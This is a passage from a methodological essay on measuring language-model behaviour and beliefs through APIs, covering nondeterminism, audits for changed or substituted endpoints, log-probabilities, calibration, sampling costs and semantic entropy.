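Near-ties are common. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues sent very short prompts to 131 inexpensive endpoints at temperature 0, three times each. More than 70% of the endpoints gave different first tokens for at least one prompt. Cai and colleagues also used greedy decoding when they compared commercial services with their own copies of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on 100 prompts. The outputs never matched exactly.

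Providers could fix the batching problem. Thinking Machines Lab describes how to write the calculations so that batch size doesn't affect them, and it has released code for this (Willison, 2025). But six months later, Michaelov and colleagues wrote that the APIs of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still didn't offer fully deterministic output. Users also can't change the temperature in GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, which is a further step away from determinism. A smaller company that hosts open-weight models could offer determinism more easily, since the code is public.

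### Tests an outsider can run

An outsider can check whether an endpoint has changed since she last used it by comparing new samples with her earlier ones. Checking whether it serves the model its provider claims would require a trusted copy of that model, which nobody outside the company has if the model is closed.

Gao and colleagues designed a test that can do either. They took 25 Wikipedia snippets in five languages and had the model write an average of ten completions for each, up to 50 tokens long. They compared these 250 completions with 250 from a reference by counting the positions where two completions of the same snippet had the same token. Suppose two September completions match at 12 positions on average, two November completions also match at 12, but a September and a November completion match at only 10. The test statistic is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4. It would be close to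 0 if nothing had changed.

Sampling noise could also produce a statistic of 4. To find out how often it would, the researcher repeatedly shuffles the completions between the two months and recalculates the statistic each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 4 or more, she concludes that the system has changed.

A test's power is the share of real differences it detects. This test, which cost less than a dollar per audit, had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models (watermarking hides a statistical pattern in the text). Its power was much lower when the only difference was between 32-bit and 16-bit weights. When one of 13 models was swapped for another, the test detected the swap every time, except for some pairs within the Llama family, where its power was about 75%.

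Cai and colleagues were less successful with the same method. On smaller models, it detected 8-bit quantisation less than 20% of the time. On larger models, it worked when all the completions came from the quantised model, but when only a fifth did, it detected a difference no more often than it would by chance. A pass is therefore good evidence against a wholesale swap but poor evidence against a subtle or partial one. Cai and colleagues also warn that two honest providers may fail the test when compared with each other because they run different software.

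The other text-based methods did no better at detecting quantisation. Classifiers trained on 10,000 samples per model to tell original models from quantised ones were 48% to 52% accurate, no better than guessing. Asking a model what it is can reveal its family name, but the answers gave the right size or precision less than 5% of the time, and a system prompt can make it name a different model. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

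Partial substitution may be easier to measure when the auditor has a trusted endpoint. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a test for relays, services that resell access to other companies' models. The auditor builds a fingerprint of each model from a reference endpoint and estimates what fraction of the relay's answers came from another model. The experiments cover 16 models from 10 families, including GPT and Claude. *DiFR* (2025) describes a further check that works only for models whose weights the auditor has. It draws about 100 completions per prompt from a local copy and checks whether the API's tokens rank as expected in that copy's logits.

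Log-probabilities make it much cheaper to detect change. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token back and record the log-probabilities of the top tokens. They repeat this ten times in each period, average each token's log-probability and measure how far the averages have moved. They tested the method on 290 slightly altered versions of five open-weight models. It scored an AUROC of 0.915, while Gao and colleagues' method scored 0.670. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random changed model above a random unchanged one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Checking one endpoint every hour for a year would cost 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices.

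They then checked 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which is some evidence that a dated model name there keeps referring to the same model. This evidence is limited because they counted only large, abrupt shifts, and the providers that replied to their questions didn't confirm any particular change. A gpt-4o endpoint on Microsoft's Azure did show a change, so a model that is stable on one service may still change on another.

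This method can miss changes that affect only later tokens, such as an adjustment that makes replies shorter. It also has difficulty detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that alters the weights very slightly, and it can't tell whether the model or the hardware changed. It requires log-probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints reachable through the gateway OpenRouter returned them.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues published a test in 2026 that needs only the model's text output. The researcher looks for prompts where the likeliest first tokens are nearly tied, so that the model sometimes produces one and sometimes another even at temperature 0. Even a small change to the model tends to break the tie, after which only one of the tokens appears. With five such prompts, 50 reference samples per prompt and three new samples per prompt at each check, the test reached an AUROC of 0.9. In 23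 days of monitoring, it found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints.

Neither of these cheap tests works as designed on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, since the first needs log-probabilities and the second needs temperature 0. The test of Gao and colleagues can still be used, since it works at default settings as long as they stay the same. Its 77.4% power was measured on Llama and Mistral models that didn't reason before answering, so it could be lower on these two models.

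Cai and colleagues think the best long-term answer is hardware that can prove which model it is running. In their trial with many simultaneous requests, secure hardware reduced throughput by less than 3%. But the provider has to adopt this hardware and let outsiders verify the result.

### What to record

A researcher should use the most specific model identifier available and keep the same records for every request in the study as for her test calls. She should turn off memory and automatic fallback. She should also save the reason each reply ended, so that she can count blocked answers separately. Anthropic's API marks refusals and gives their category.

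She also needs control prompts that stay the same throughout the study. A set like that of Gao and colleagues, with 25 prompts and ten samples each, would be enough if she ran it on the first day, midway through and on the last day. Some controls should be factual questions on which the model is nearly evenly split, because those are the most sensitive to small changes. If the controls shift along with the answer about rivers, the system has probably changed. If only the rivers answer shifts, a general change is less likely, though a new filter or search tool could affect one topic alone.

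She should also mix the questions and controls together in random order every day. If she asks in the first week whether the Amazon is longer than the Nile, and in the second whether the Nile is longer than the Amazon, an update in between could make the answers look incoherent. A test at the 5% level, run daily for 30 days on an unchanged system, will raise one or two false alarms on average. After an alarm, a second batch of controls can show whether the system really changed.

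Michaelov and colleagues recommend reporting at least the approximate model version and the date. Readers can then tell when they should not expect the same behaviour. Publishing the full responses as well would let others reanalyse them after the provider retires the model.

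## Reading a belief from log-probabilities

Some APIs still return log-probabilities, and with one of these a user can get a number for the model's belief from a single short call. She turns hidden reasoning off, asks "Is the Amazon longer than the Nile? Answer Yes or No", and requests as many alternatives for the first token as the service allows. Suppose the response lists four tokens:

| Token | Log-probability | Probability |
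|---|---|---|
| Yes | −0.48 | 0.62 |
| No | −1.56 | 0.21 |
| yes | −2.53 | 0.08 |
| no | −3.51 | 0.03 |

These probabilities add up to 0.94, and the other 0.06 belongs to tokens that the API did not list. "Yes" and "yes" are the same answer, so she adds their probabilities to get 0.70. "No" and "no" together have 0.24. She then normalises the two totals, dividing each by 0.94 so that they add up to 1, which gives 0.74 for "yes".

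Normalising ignores the unlisted 0.06. The right value would be 0.76 if all of it belonged to other ways of writing "Yes", such as "YES", and 0.70 if all of it belonged to ways of writing "No". The range is always as wide as the unlisted probability.

*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) defines coverage as the total probability of the valid answers among the top five tokens. It flags cases with coverage below 0.90 and excludes them from analyses that need the full distribution. In the remaining cases, the range is at most 0.10 wide. The rivers example passes, with coverage of 0.94.

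Low coverage can also mean that the model tends not to answer yes or no. Suppose "It", as in "It depends how you measure", has a probability of 0.50, while "Yes" has 0.37 and "No" has 0.13. The normalised value is again 0.74, but half of the probability is on a reply that rejects the question. The user should report the 0.50 along with the 0.74.

The first token may not be the whole answer, since "No" can begin "No one agrees on this". *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* handles a similar problem with numbers. Some models write "23" as two tokens, so the probability of "23" is the probability of "2" multiplied by the probability that "3" comes next. A reply counts as "2" only if the model stops after the "2".

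### Wording and question format

Many answers can be worded in more ways than "Yes" can. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) point out in *Surface Form Competition* that "computer" and "PC" may express the same answer, so its probability is split between them. If only "computer" is among the options, a wrong option with a single usual name can get a higher probability.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures this competition as the total probability of all wordings of the answers minus that of the wordings given as options. If the options are "Yes" and "No", the competition from lower-case spellings is 0.08 + 0.03 = 0.11, and the unlisted tokens may add to it. The paper also shows when competition can't change which answer wins. "Yes" leads "No" by 0.41, and all the other tokens together have only 0.17, so the model would still favour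 "Yes" even if "No" received all of that, though how strongly it favours "Yes" remains unsettled.

Holtzman and colleagues correct for competition by reweighing each option according to how likely it would be in that kind of task anyway. A user can apply this to a model that tends to say yes. Suppose she replaces both rivers with "N/A" and the model still gives "Yes" 0.60 and "No" 0.40, odds of 1.5 to 1. The real question gave 0.70 to 0.24, or 2.9 to 1. Dividing 2.9 by 1.5 leaves odds of about 1.9 to 1, a probability of 0.66 for "Yes". As a check, she can ask whether the Nile is longer than the Amazon and apply the same correction. The probability of "Yes" should then be about 0.34.

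No correction removes every effect of the prompt, so a researcher should try several wordings and report how much the results vary. If the probabilities range from 0.55 to 0.85, the second decimal place of any single reading is not meaningful.

### P(True)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied a version of this procedure at Anthropic, on models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They gave the model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False", and read the probability of "(A)", which they called P(True). For the rivers, the question could be "Which river is longer, the Amazon or the Nile?" and the proposed answer "The Amazon".

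They judged the results by calibration. A model is calibrated if about 74% of the answers it assigns a 74% probability are right, and likewise for every other probability. On true/false questions made from BIG Bench, a large collection of tests, the largest model was well calibrated except at the extremes, where it was overconfident. Calibration generally improved with model size.

Calibration also depended on the format. On multiple-choice questions, the prompt had to list the options before the model chose, since otherwise probability would be split between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Replacing one option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration worse, and adding twenty worked examples to the prompt didn't help.

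P(True) worked less well when the model had written the proposed answer itself. Without examples in the prompt, it was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Calibration became reasonable with twenty examples, and showing the model five of its own attempts also helped on questions with short answers. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may be harder to judge because they lie close to its boundary between true and false. Someone measuring a belief about rivers can avoid this by supplying the statement herself.

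### Calibration before and after post-training

Most of these results come from base models, which are trained only to predict text. Commercial models also go through post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions and often rewards replies that people or programs rate highly.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why learning to predict text tends to produce calibration. Training reduces the model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. Suppose that on a set of questions with two possible answers, a model gives its favoured answer a probability of 70% but is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss is −(0.6 ln 0.7 + 0.4 ln 0.3) = 0.696. Lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. Training should find such an easy improvement, provided the model can predict,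 before it starts writing, which answer it is likely to give.

Rewarding correct answers creates a different incentive. Suppose a model's favoured answer has a 60% chance of being right and the only other answer has a 40% chance. Always giving the favoured answer makes the model right 60% of the time, while giving the two answers 60% and 40% of the time makes it right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. The reward therefore pushes the model towards always giving its favoured answer, however doubtful that answer is.

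The experiments fit this explanation. Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They measured confidence in an answer as its share of 50 sampled answers to the question, which for a one-token answer should approximate the token probability. Nearly all the base models, including the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Many post-trained models were poorly calibrated, and these were usually overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and the one fine-tuned only on example replies were better calibrated than the one also trained on preferences between pairs of replies.

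OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's confidence in options A to D with its accuracy on part of MMLU. The base model was highly calibrated, and post-training made its calibration significantly worse.

Overconfidence varies a great deal between models, even those from the same company. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while answers that GPT-3.5 gave a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

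Badly calibrated probabilities can still help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, imagine a model that assigns a probability of 0.9 to all its right answers and 0.8 to all its wrong ones. Its probabilities are miscalibrated but separate the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly.

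Plaut and colleagues tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets and found most of them clearly overconfident. The probability of the chosen letter still helped predict whether the answer was right, and was a better predictor in more accurate models. GPT-4 Turbo answered 87% of the questions correctly and had an AUROC of 0.855, while Falcon 7B answered 29% correctly and had an AUROC of 0.518, hardly better than guessing. Across the 14 models, accuracy correlated strongly with AUROC (r = 0.83) but not with calibration error (r = −0.21). The researchers therefore expect more capable models to be better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but not better calibrated, though 14 models from 2024 or earlier are limited evidence about today's models.

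### Evidence from 2026

There is little evidence on the newest models, because outsiders can test token probabilities only when an API returns them. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) tested nine models but could get log-probabilities from only two, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o-mini, neither of which is a current flagship. Depending on the dataset, the two models correctly answered 83% to 93% of yes/no questions about short passages, logical inference and biomedical research. Yet when Sun and colleagues normalised the first-token probabilities of "Yes" and "No", 65% to 94% of the scores were above 0.99.

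A common correction is temperature scaling. The researcher converts a probability *p* into log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), divides by a number *T*, and converts the result back into a probability. She chooses the *T* that gives the best fit on questions whose answers she knows. The scaling changes the probabilities after the model has produced them, so it works even if the API doesn't accept a temperature setting.

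Kadavath and colleagues found that a single temperature, *T* = 2.5, largely corrected one post-trained model's calibration on three different tests. It would turn the 0.74 for the rivers into 0.61. But Sun and colleagues fitted temperatures ranging from 1.9 to 6.8. A score of 0.99 becomes 0.92 at the lowest and 0.66 at the highest, so a researcher can't simply reuse a temperature from another study. She could fit one to her own model using other geographical comparisons, such as which of two mountains is higher.

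For answers longer than a word, researchers can average the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the reply. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) uses this average to estimate whether a model knows the answer to a factual question. The strength of the signal varied across the three model families tested, in line with how much each family's post-training had emphasised calibration, but three families are too few to show that this was the cause. The average also mixes uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about the wording. For example, a model asked for the capital of France may split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", even though both give the same answer.

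Calibration helps the user judge how far to trust an answer, but it doesn't measure how strongly the model believes it. People can be sincerely overconfident, and perhaps models can too. If post-training made the model more confident about rivers, 0.74 may be its belief, and the scaled value of 0.61 is only a better estimate of its chance of being right. If post-training changed how the model answers but not what it believes, 0.61 may be closer to the belief. Log-probabilities alone can't show which of these happened. Testing which number better predicts the model's choices in other situations, such as whether it accepts a bet, would help.

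### Probabilities after a chain of reasoning

If a model reasons before it answers, the probability of "Yes" depends on the reasoning it has written. Suppose the question is whether the Amazon is longer than the Nile. If the model compares published lengths and concludes "so the Amazon is longer", "Yes" might then have a probability of 0.99, mostly because any other answer would contradict that conclusion. On another run, the model might use different measurements, conclude that the Nile is longer, and give "Yes" a probability of 0.02.

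To get the overall probability, one has to average over all the chains of reasoning the model might produce, weighted by how likely each is:

P(Yes) = Σ P(chain) × P(Yes | chain).

If 70% of the chains favour the Amazon and 30% favour the Nile, the overall probability of the Amazon is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.02, or about 0.70. A single run shows either 0.99 or 0.02, so the user can estimate the overall probability only by running the model many times.

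Log-probabilities measure a model's immediate answer only if "Yes" or "No" comes at the start of its reply. Turning off hidden reasoning isn't enough if the user asks the model to explain its thinking in the visible reply first.

Averaging over chains doesn't guarantee calibration either. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were calibrated on maths problems when they answered immediately but not when they reasoned first. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but well under 100% of the samples agreed with it, so the models appeared underconfident. This fits their theory, because a model usually can't predict its final answer before working through the problem.

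### Surprisal and sentences the user chooses

The surprisal of a token is its log-probability with the sign reversed. A token with a probability of 0.62 has a surprisal of 0.48, and one with a probability of 0.001 has a surprisal of 6.9. The sum of the surprisals of all the tokens in a sentence measures how unlikely the model was to write it. A researcher can therefore test any sentence she chooses, even one the model would never produce.

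In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared reading a model's probabilities directly with asking the model about language. To test grammar directly, they checked whether the model gave "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied". They also asked the model in a prompt which of two such sentences was better English, or whether a single sentence was good English. Two further tasks were predicting the last word of a sentence and choosing a plausible ending, such as "arrow" over "interview" after "The archer released the".

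Hu and Levy tested three Flan-T5 models and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. Direct measurement nearly always gave the best results. Direct measurement and prompting also agreed less as the task and the prompt moved further from plain next-word prediction. They conclude that failing a prompted test isn't conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

Their experiments tested knowledge of language, and sentence probabilities come close to measuring a model's knowledge of which sentences are likely. The result doesn't show that these probabilities are also the best measure of beliefs about the world. The probability of "The Amazon is longer than the Nile" also depends on how often people write that sentence, so a popular falsehood could score higher than an obscure truth. The question "Is the Amazon longer than the Nile?" is at least about whether the claim is true, although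 the answer also depends on the model's tendency to say yes.

*Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (Katz, 2026) combines the two approaches by measuring the surprisal of fixed answers to a question. The prompt ends just before a rating from 1 to 5, and the digit with the lowest surprisal is the model's preferred rating. Katz measures uncertainty with entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, which is higher when the probability is more spread out. Suppose 1 means "certainly the Nile" and 5 means "certainly the Amazon". A model that puts all its probability on 3 has the same average rating as one that splits it equally between 1 and 5, but the first has an entropy of 0 and the second 0.69. In Katz's classification tasks, entropy tended to separate ambiguous items from easier ones.

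Without log-probabilities, some of these measurements only become more expensive, while others become impossible in practice:

| Measurement | API lists up to 20 alternatives | API returns text only |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" against "No" | One call | Many calls |
| Ratings from 1 to 5 | One call, if all five digits are listed | Many calls |
| Confidence in a reply the model wrote | The call that produced it | Many calls, with replies grouped by meaning |
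| Two fixed continuations, such as "leaves" and "water" | Only if both are listed | Impossible in practice if either is rare |
| Surprisal of a given sentence | Only if every token can be listed in turn | Impossible in practice |

A sentence with a surprisal of 20 has a probability of *e*⁻²⁰, so the user would see it on average once in about 485 million replies.

OpenAI once allowed this kind of measurement, but in 2023 it removed access to the log-probabilities of arbitrary tokens from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, two days before a conference accepted the paper by Hu and Levy.

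A researcher who sees only a model's text output can still show it two sentences and ask which is grammatical, but this tests something different. According to Michaelov and colleagues, previous work suggests that such questions favour larger and more heavily fine-tuned models. Closed models are often both, so comparisons based on these questions could overrate them relative to open-weight models.

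## Estimating probabilities from repeated samples

A user whose API returns only text can still estimate the probability of "Yes" by asking about the rivers many times and counting. Score each "Yes" as 1 and any other answer as 0. If "Yes" has probability *p*, the variance of one answer is *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent answers divides the variance by *n*, so the standard error of the observed frequency is

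√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The frequency falls within 1.96 standard errors of *p* about 95% of the time. To get a 95% interval of plus or minus *d*, she therefore needs *n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*² answers. If *p* is 0.8, an interval of plus or minus 0.05 takes about 246 answers and one of plus or minus 0.01 takes about 6,150. Making the interval five times narrower takes 25 times as many answers, whereas a log-probability would have given her *p* in one call.

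The researcher doesn't know *p* in advance, but 385 answers are enough to estimate any *p* with a margin of error of plus or minus 0.05, because the number of answers needed is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 0.5.

The standard error formula is unreliable for rare answers. If "No" never appears in 300 answers, its observed frequency and estimated standard error are both 0, which wrongly suggests certainty. An upper bound on its probability is more informative. An answer with probability *p* fails to appear in 300 calls with probability (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound is about 1%. For *n* calls in which the answer never appears, the bound is close to 3/*n*.

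To have a 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 answer at least once, a researcher needs about 30,000 calls (the solution to 1 − 0.9999ⁿ = 0.95). She can infer little about how rare the answer is from seeing it once. To estimate its probability to within 50% of its true value, also with 95% confidence, she would need about 154,000 calls.

### What the calls cost

Anthropic charges $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5, and bills hidden reasoning as output. If the question takes 40 tokens and the answer takes 5, a call costs $0.000325 with reasoning off. If the model first generates 500 tokens of reasoning, the call costs $0.0128, about 40 times as much.

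| Goal | Calls | Cost without reasoning | Cost with 500 reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.8, to within 0.05 | 246 | $0.08 | $3.15 |
| *p* = 0.8, to within 0.01 | 6,150 | $2.00 | $79 |
| A 1-in-10,000 answer, at least once | 30,000 | $9.75 | $385 |

Prompt caching, which makes repeated input cheaper, wouldn't help here because the prompt has to be at least 512 tokens long.

A good estimate for a single question costs little, but cost becomes a constraint when a study has many questions. With reasoning on, 500 questions at 246 calls each would cost about $1,600, and using five wordings of each question would raise that to nearly $8,000.

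### What the frequency estimates

With reasoning on, the frequency estimates the overall probability of "Yes", averaged over all the chains of reasoning the model might have produced.

Log-probabilities would hardly reduce the number of calls needed to estimate this average. In the earlier example, 70% of the chains gave "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and 30% gave it 0.02, for an overall probability of about 0.70. The variance of one sampled answer is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21, and differences between the chains account for 0.20 of it. A user who could read the exact probability of "Yes" at the end of each chain would still need about 94% as many calls for an equally precise estimate.

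The frequency also depends on how the provider samples tokens. When the provider fixes temperature and top_p, as on Claude Opus 5, repeated samples estimate the served distribution, which is the one those settings produce. If the fixed top_p has excluded an unlikely answer, an upper bound calculated from that answer's absence holds for the served distribution but not for the model's own probabilities, and the model will look more certain than it is.

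The served distribution is the better choice for predicting what the product will output, but researchers studying the model's belief can't see doubts below the cut-off. Using temperature 0, on services that still accept it, would be worse because it would hide almost every answer except the most likely one.

### Errors that more answers don't reduce

The standard error measures only random variation from sampling. Prompt wording is a separate source of error, and repeating the same prompt doesn't reduce it.

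Suppose the probability of "Yes" averages 0.80 over all reasonable wordings of the rivers question, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between wordings. If the user picks one wording and asks it 250 times, her estimate of that average has a standard error of about 0.10. Nearly all of this error comes from the choice of wording, so 6,000 more answers to the same wording would barely reduce it. Collecting ten answers to each of 25 wordings would take the same number of calls as her original 250 and give a standard error of about 0.03.

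Rewording a question can change the model's answer. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) divides confident errors by whether some paraphrase, instruction or decoding setting makes the model answer correctly. If one does, the paper calls the error a semantic illusion. A user who tried only the original wording might get the same wrong answer a thousand times and conclude that the model didn't know the right one.

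To test whether a wording matters, a researcher has to compare two sets of answers, since two single answers can differ by chance. Suppose one wording produces 80 "Yes" answers out of 100 and another produces 68. The difference is 0.12 and its 95% margin is also about 0.12, so she can't quite rule out chance. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) extends this comparison to free text. The method replaces one word of a prompt with a close neighbour, samples answers to both versions, and measures how similar the answers are within each set and between the two. If answers from different sets are less alike than answers from the same set, the word matters. In one example, a model's legal advice depended on the person's name, which should have been irrelevant.

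Some errors remain even with a large set of wordings, including drift and the model's tendency to say yes. If a model that outputs "Yes" 62% of the time is replaced halfway through a study by one that outputs it 80% of the time, 6,000 answers will produce a narrow interval around 71%, which is wrong for both models. Large samples can make such a change during the study more likely because they take longer to collect.

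### Answers that share a chain of reasoning

The formulas above assume that the answers are independent, which they are not if they are generated from the same reasoning text. If that text happens to conclude in favour of the Amazon, all of the answers are more likely to be "Yes".

The intraclass correlation, *r*, measures how strong this effect is. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between chains. At *r* = 0 the shared text makes no difference, and at *r* = 1 all the answers from one chain are the same. If each chain produces *m* answers, the effective sample size is

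*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

Smolin and Wilder found correlations of around 0.5 in two open-weight models. With a correlation of 0.5, 25 answers in groups of five give as much information as 25 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 8, independent answers. If *p* is 0.8, the standard error is 0.14, but a user who ignored the grouping would report 0.08.

Drawing more answers from the same chains soon stops helping. With *k* chains and a correlation of *r* between answers from the same chain, the effective sample size cannot exceed *k*/*r*. Five chains with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore equivalent to at most ten independent answers, even if the user draws a million. New chains are a better use of the user's money. The same formula applies to the wording example, with wordings in place of chains.

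An outsider can most easily avoid the problem by starting a new conversation for every answer. Asking five times in one conversation produces a group of answers that may be even more correlated, because the earlier answers are in the model's context.

Separate calls give a valid standard error, but they can't show where the variance comes from. If 70% of the answers are "Yes", every chain of thought might end with the model still undecided, giving "Yes" a probability of 0.7. Or 70% of the chains could end with the model sure of "Yes" and the rest with it sure of "No". The total variance is 0.21 in both cases.

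Telling these cases apart requires several answers from the same chain of reasoning. A researcher running an open-weight model can stop it after the reasoning and sample the answer many times. Claude Opus 5 doesn't allow prefilling, and Anthropic says the API rejects reasoning blocks that a user has edited or partly dropped. The user can send back a finished turn and ask a follow-up question, but the model's first answer will influence the next one, as will the reasoning. The user can therefore measure the total variance but has no clean way to separate the variance between chains from the variance within them.

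### Semantic entropy

Counting answers is easy when they are "Yes" or "No". With free text, a model may word the same answer ten different ways, and a simple count would treat these as ten different answers. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) presents a method that counts meanings instead of wordings. Its purpose is to detect confabulations, the paper's term for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. For example, a model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets might name the right variant on one call and a different variant on the next.

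The method works as follows.

1. **Sample.** Ask the question ten times at temperature 1. Farquhar and colleagues also drew one answer at temperature 0.1, to serve as the model's best answer, and checked whether that one was right.

2. **Group the answers by meaning.** Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" entail each other as answers to "What is the capital of France?", although the single word asserts nothing by itself. A second model judges entailment. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 for this because it agreed well with human raters. It is enough to compare a new answer with one member of each existing group.

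3. **Give each group a probability.** If the API returns log-probabilities, add up the probabilities of the answers in the group, adjusted for length, and normalise the totals. If it returns only text, use the group's share of the ten answers. This text-only version is called discrete semantic entropy.

4. **Compute the entropy**, −Σ *p* ln *p*, over the groups.

Suppose a user asks a model "Which is the longest river in the world?" ten times, and six answers mean the Nile, three mean the Amazon and one means that it depends on how the rivers are measured. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

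To get a degree of belief in any one answer, the user needs the shares from step 3 (here 0.6 for the Nile and 0.3 for the Amazon), not the entropy. If she cares about a particular claim, she can sort the replies by their relation to it. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses a version of this in which a small language model classifies each of 25 fresh replies as entailing the claim, contradicting it or neutral.

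Farquhar and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions, including trivia, biology and school mathematics. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.790. Ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers, scored 0.691, and a version of P(True) scored 0.698. The text-only version of semantic entropy performed about as well as the version that uses log-probabilities.

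The comparison also included a method that requires white-box access, a logistic regression trained on the model's final activations. It scored 0.687, and did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. An observer can therefore learn more from text samples than from a simple probe of the activations, though more sophisticated probes may score higher.

For longer texts, the team had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people, then split the biographies into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Claims whose answers varied were more likely to be false. The discrete version did better overall than asking GPT-4 directly whether a claim was true.

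Grouping answers by meaning takes judgement. When asked when a television service had launched, the models gave the full date in some answers and only the year in others. The method put these answers in different groups, which indicated uncertainty where there was probably none.

### Criticism of semantic entropy

Entropy estimated from only ten samples tends to be too low, because meanings that happen not to come up contribute nothing to the estimate. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to counting the species in a forest from a short walk. Under a simple model in which a few meanings are common and the rest increasingly rare, ten samples can be expected to miss at least one meaning if there are more than four.

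Ecologists estimate how much they have missed from the number of species they have seen exactly once. In the river example, one of the ten answers had a meaning that no other answer shared, which suggests that the observed meanings cover about 90% of the probability (1 − 1/10). McCabe and colleagues combined this idea with a measure of how similar the answers are. On biomedical questions, their correction reduced the mean squared error from 1.6–2.0 to 0.7–0.8, measured against an estimate from 100 samples with log-probabilities. *SENECA* (2026) proposes another small-sample estimator and reports that it was more accurate than existing ones in tests on 72 distributions.

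No correction of this kind helps much if all ten answers agree, and with newer models they often do. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested three GPT models and Llama 3.3 70B on seven benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, all the answers fell into one group on 39% to 99% of the questions that the models got wrong. The entropy is then 0, the same as for a right answer given with full confidence. For GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62, so it was often no better than guessing.

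Pawar and colleagues, who work at the bank BNY, grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings instead of by entailment, so this isn't quite a test of the original method. Embeddings can be nearly the same for two answers that differ only in a date. A text-only measure that kept the degrees of similarity, without grouping answers, scored 0.54 to 0.77 on the same data. A score based on log-probabilities reached 0.56 to 0.81, even though the API returned them only for the chosen tokens. The text therefore still contains some of the information that discrete semantic entropy misses, and log-probabilities often contain a little more.

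Post-training may be one reason for the agreement. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) compared a base version of Qwen3-14B with the post-trained version. The base model's ten answers all had the same meaning on 1.0% of questions, compared with 28.5% for the post-trained model. The effect was much smaller in other model families, at 5.5% for a Llama model and 1.0% for a Mistral model. The figures also depend heavily on how answers are grouped. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, grouping by shared words gave a rate of 40%, while grouping by embeddings gave 79%. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, but its main result fits the earlier finding by Nakkiran and colleagues that post-training tends to make models overconfident.

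Most of this criticism concerns catching errors, which is a different aim from measuring belief. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times may believe it, in which case an entropy of 0 is correct. Farquhar and colleagues said from the start that their method doesn't detect errors a model makes consistently, or cases where it systematically misleads the user. As with log-probabilities, though, post-training may have changed how the model answers more than what it believes. Ten matching answers are weak evidence in any case, since another answer with a probability of 26% would still fail to appear about 5% of the time.

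High entropy can mislead too. One question in the tests by Pawar and colleagues asks how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, and 6, 7, 12 and 15 are all acceptable because the number depends on the jurisdiction. A model that gives a different one each time may know the subject well. The order of the rivers is ambiguous in the same way, because it depends on where one starts measuring. Before reading varied answers as doubt, the user should specify the jurisdiction or starting point in the question and see whether the variation goes away.

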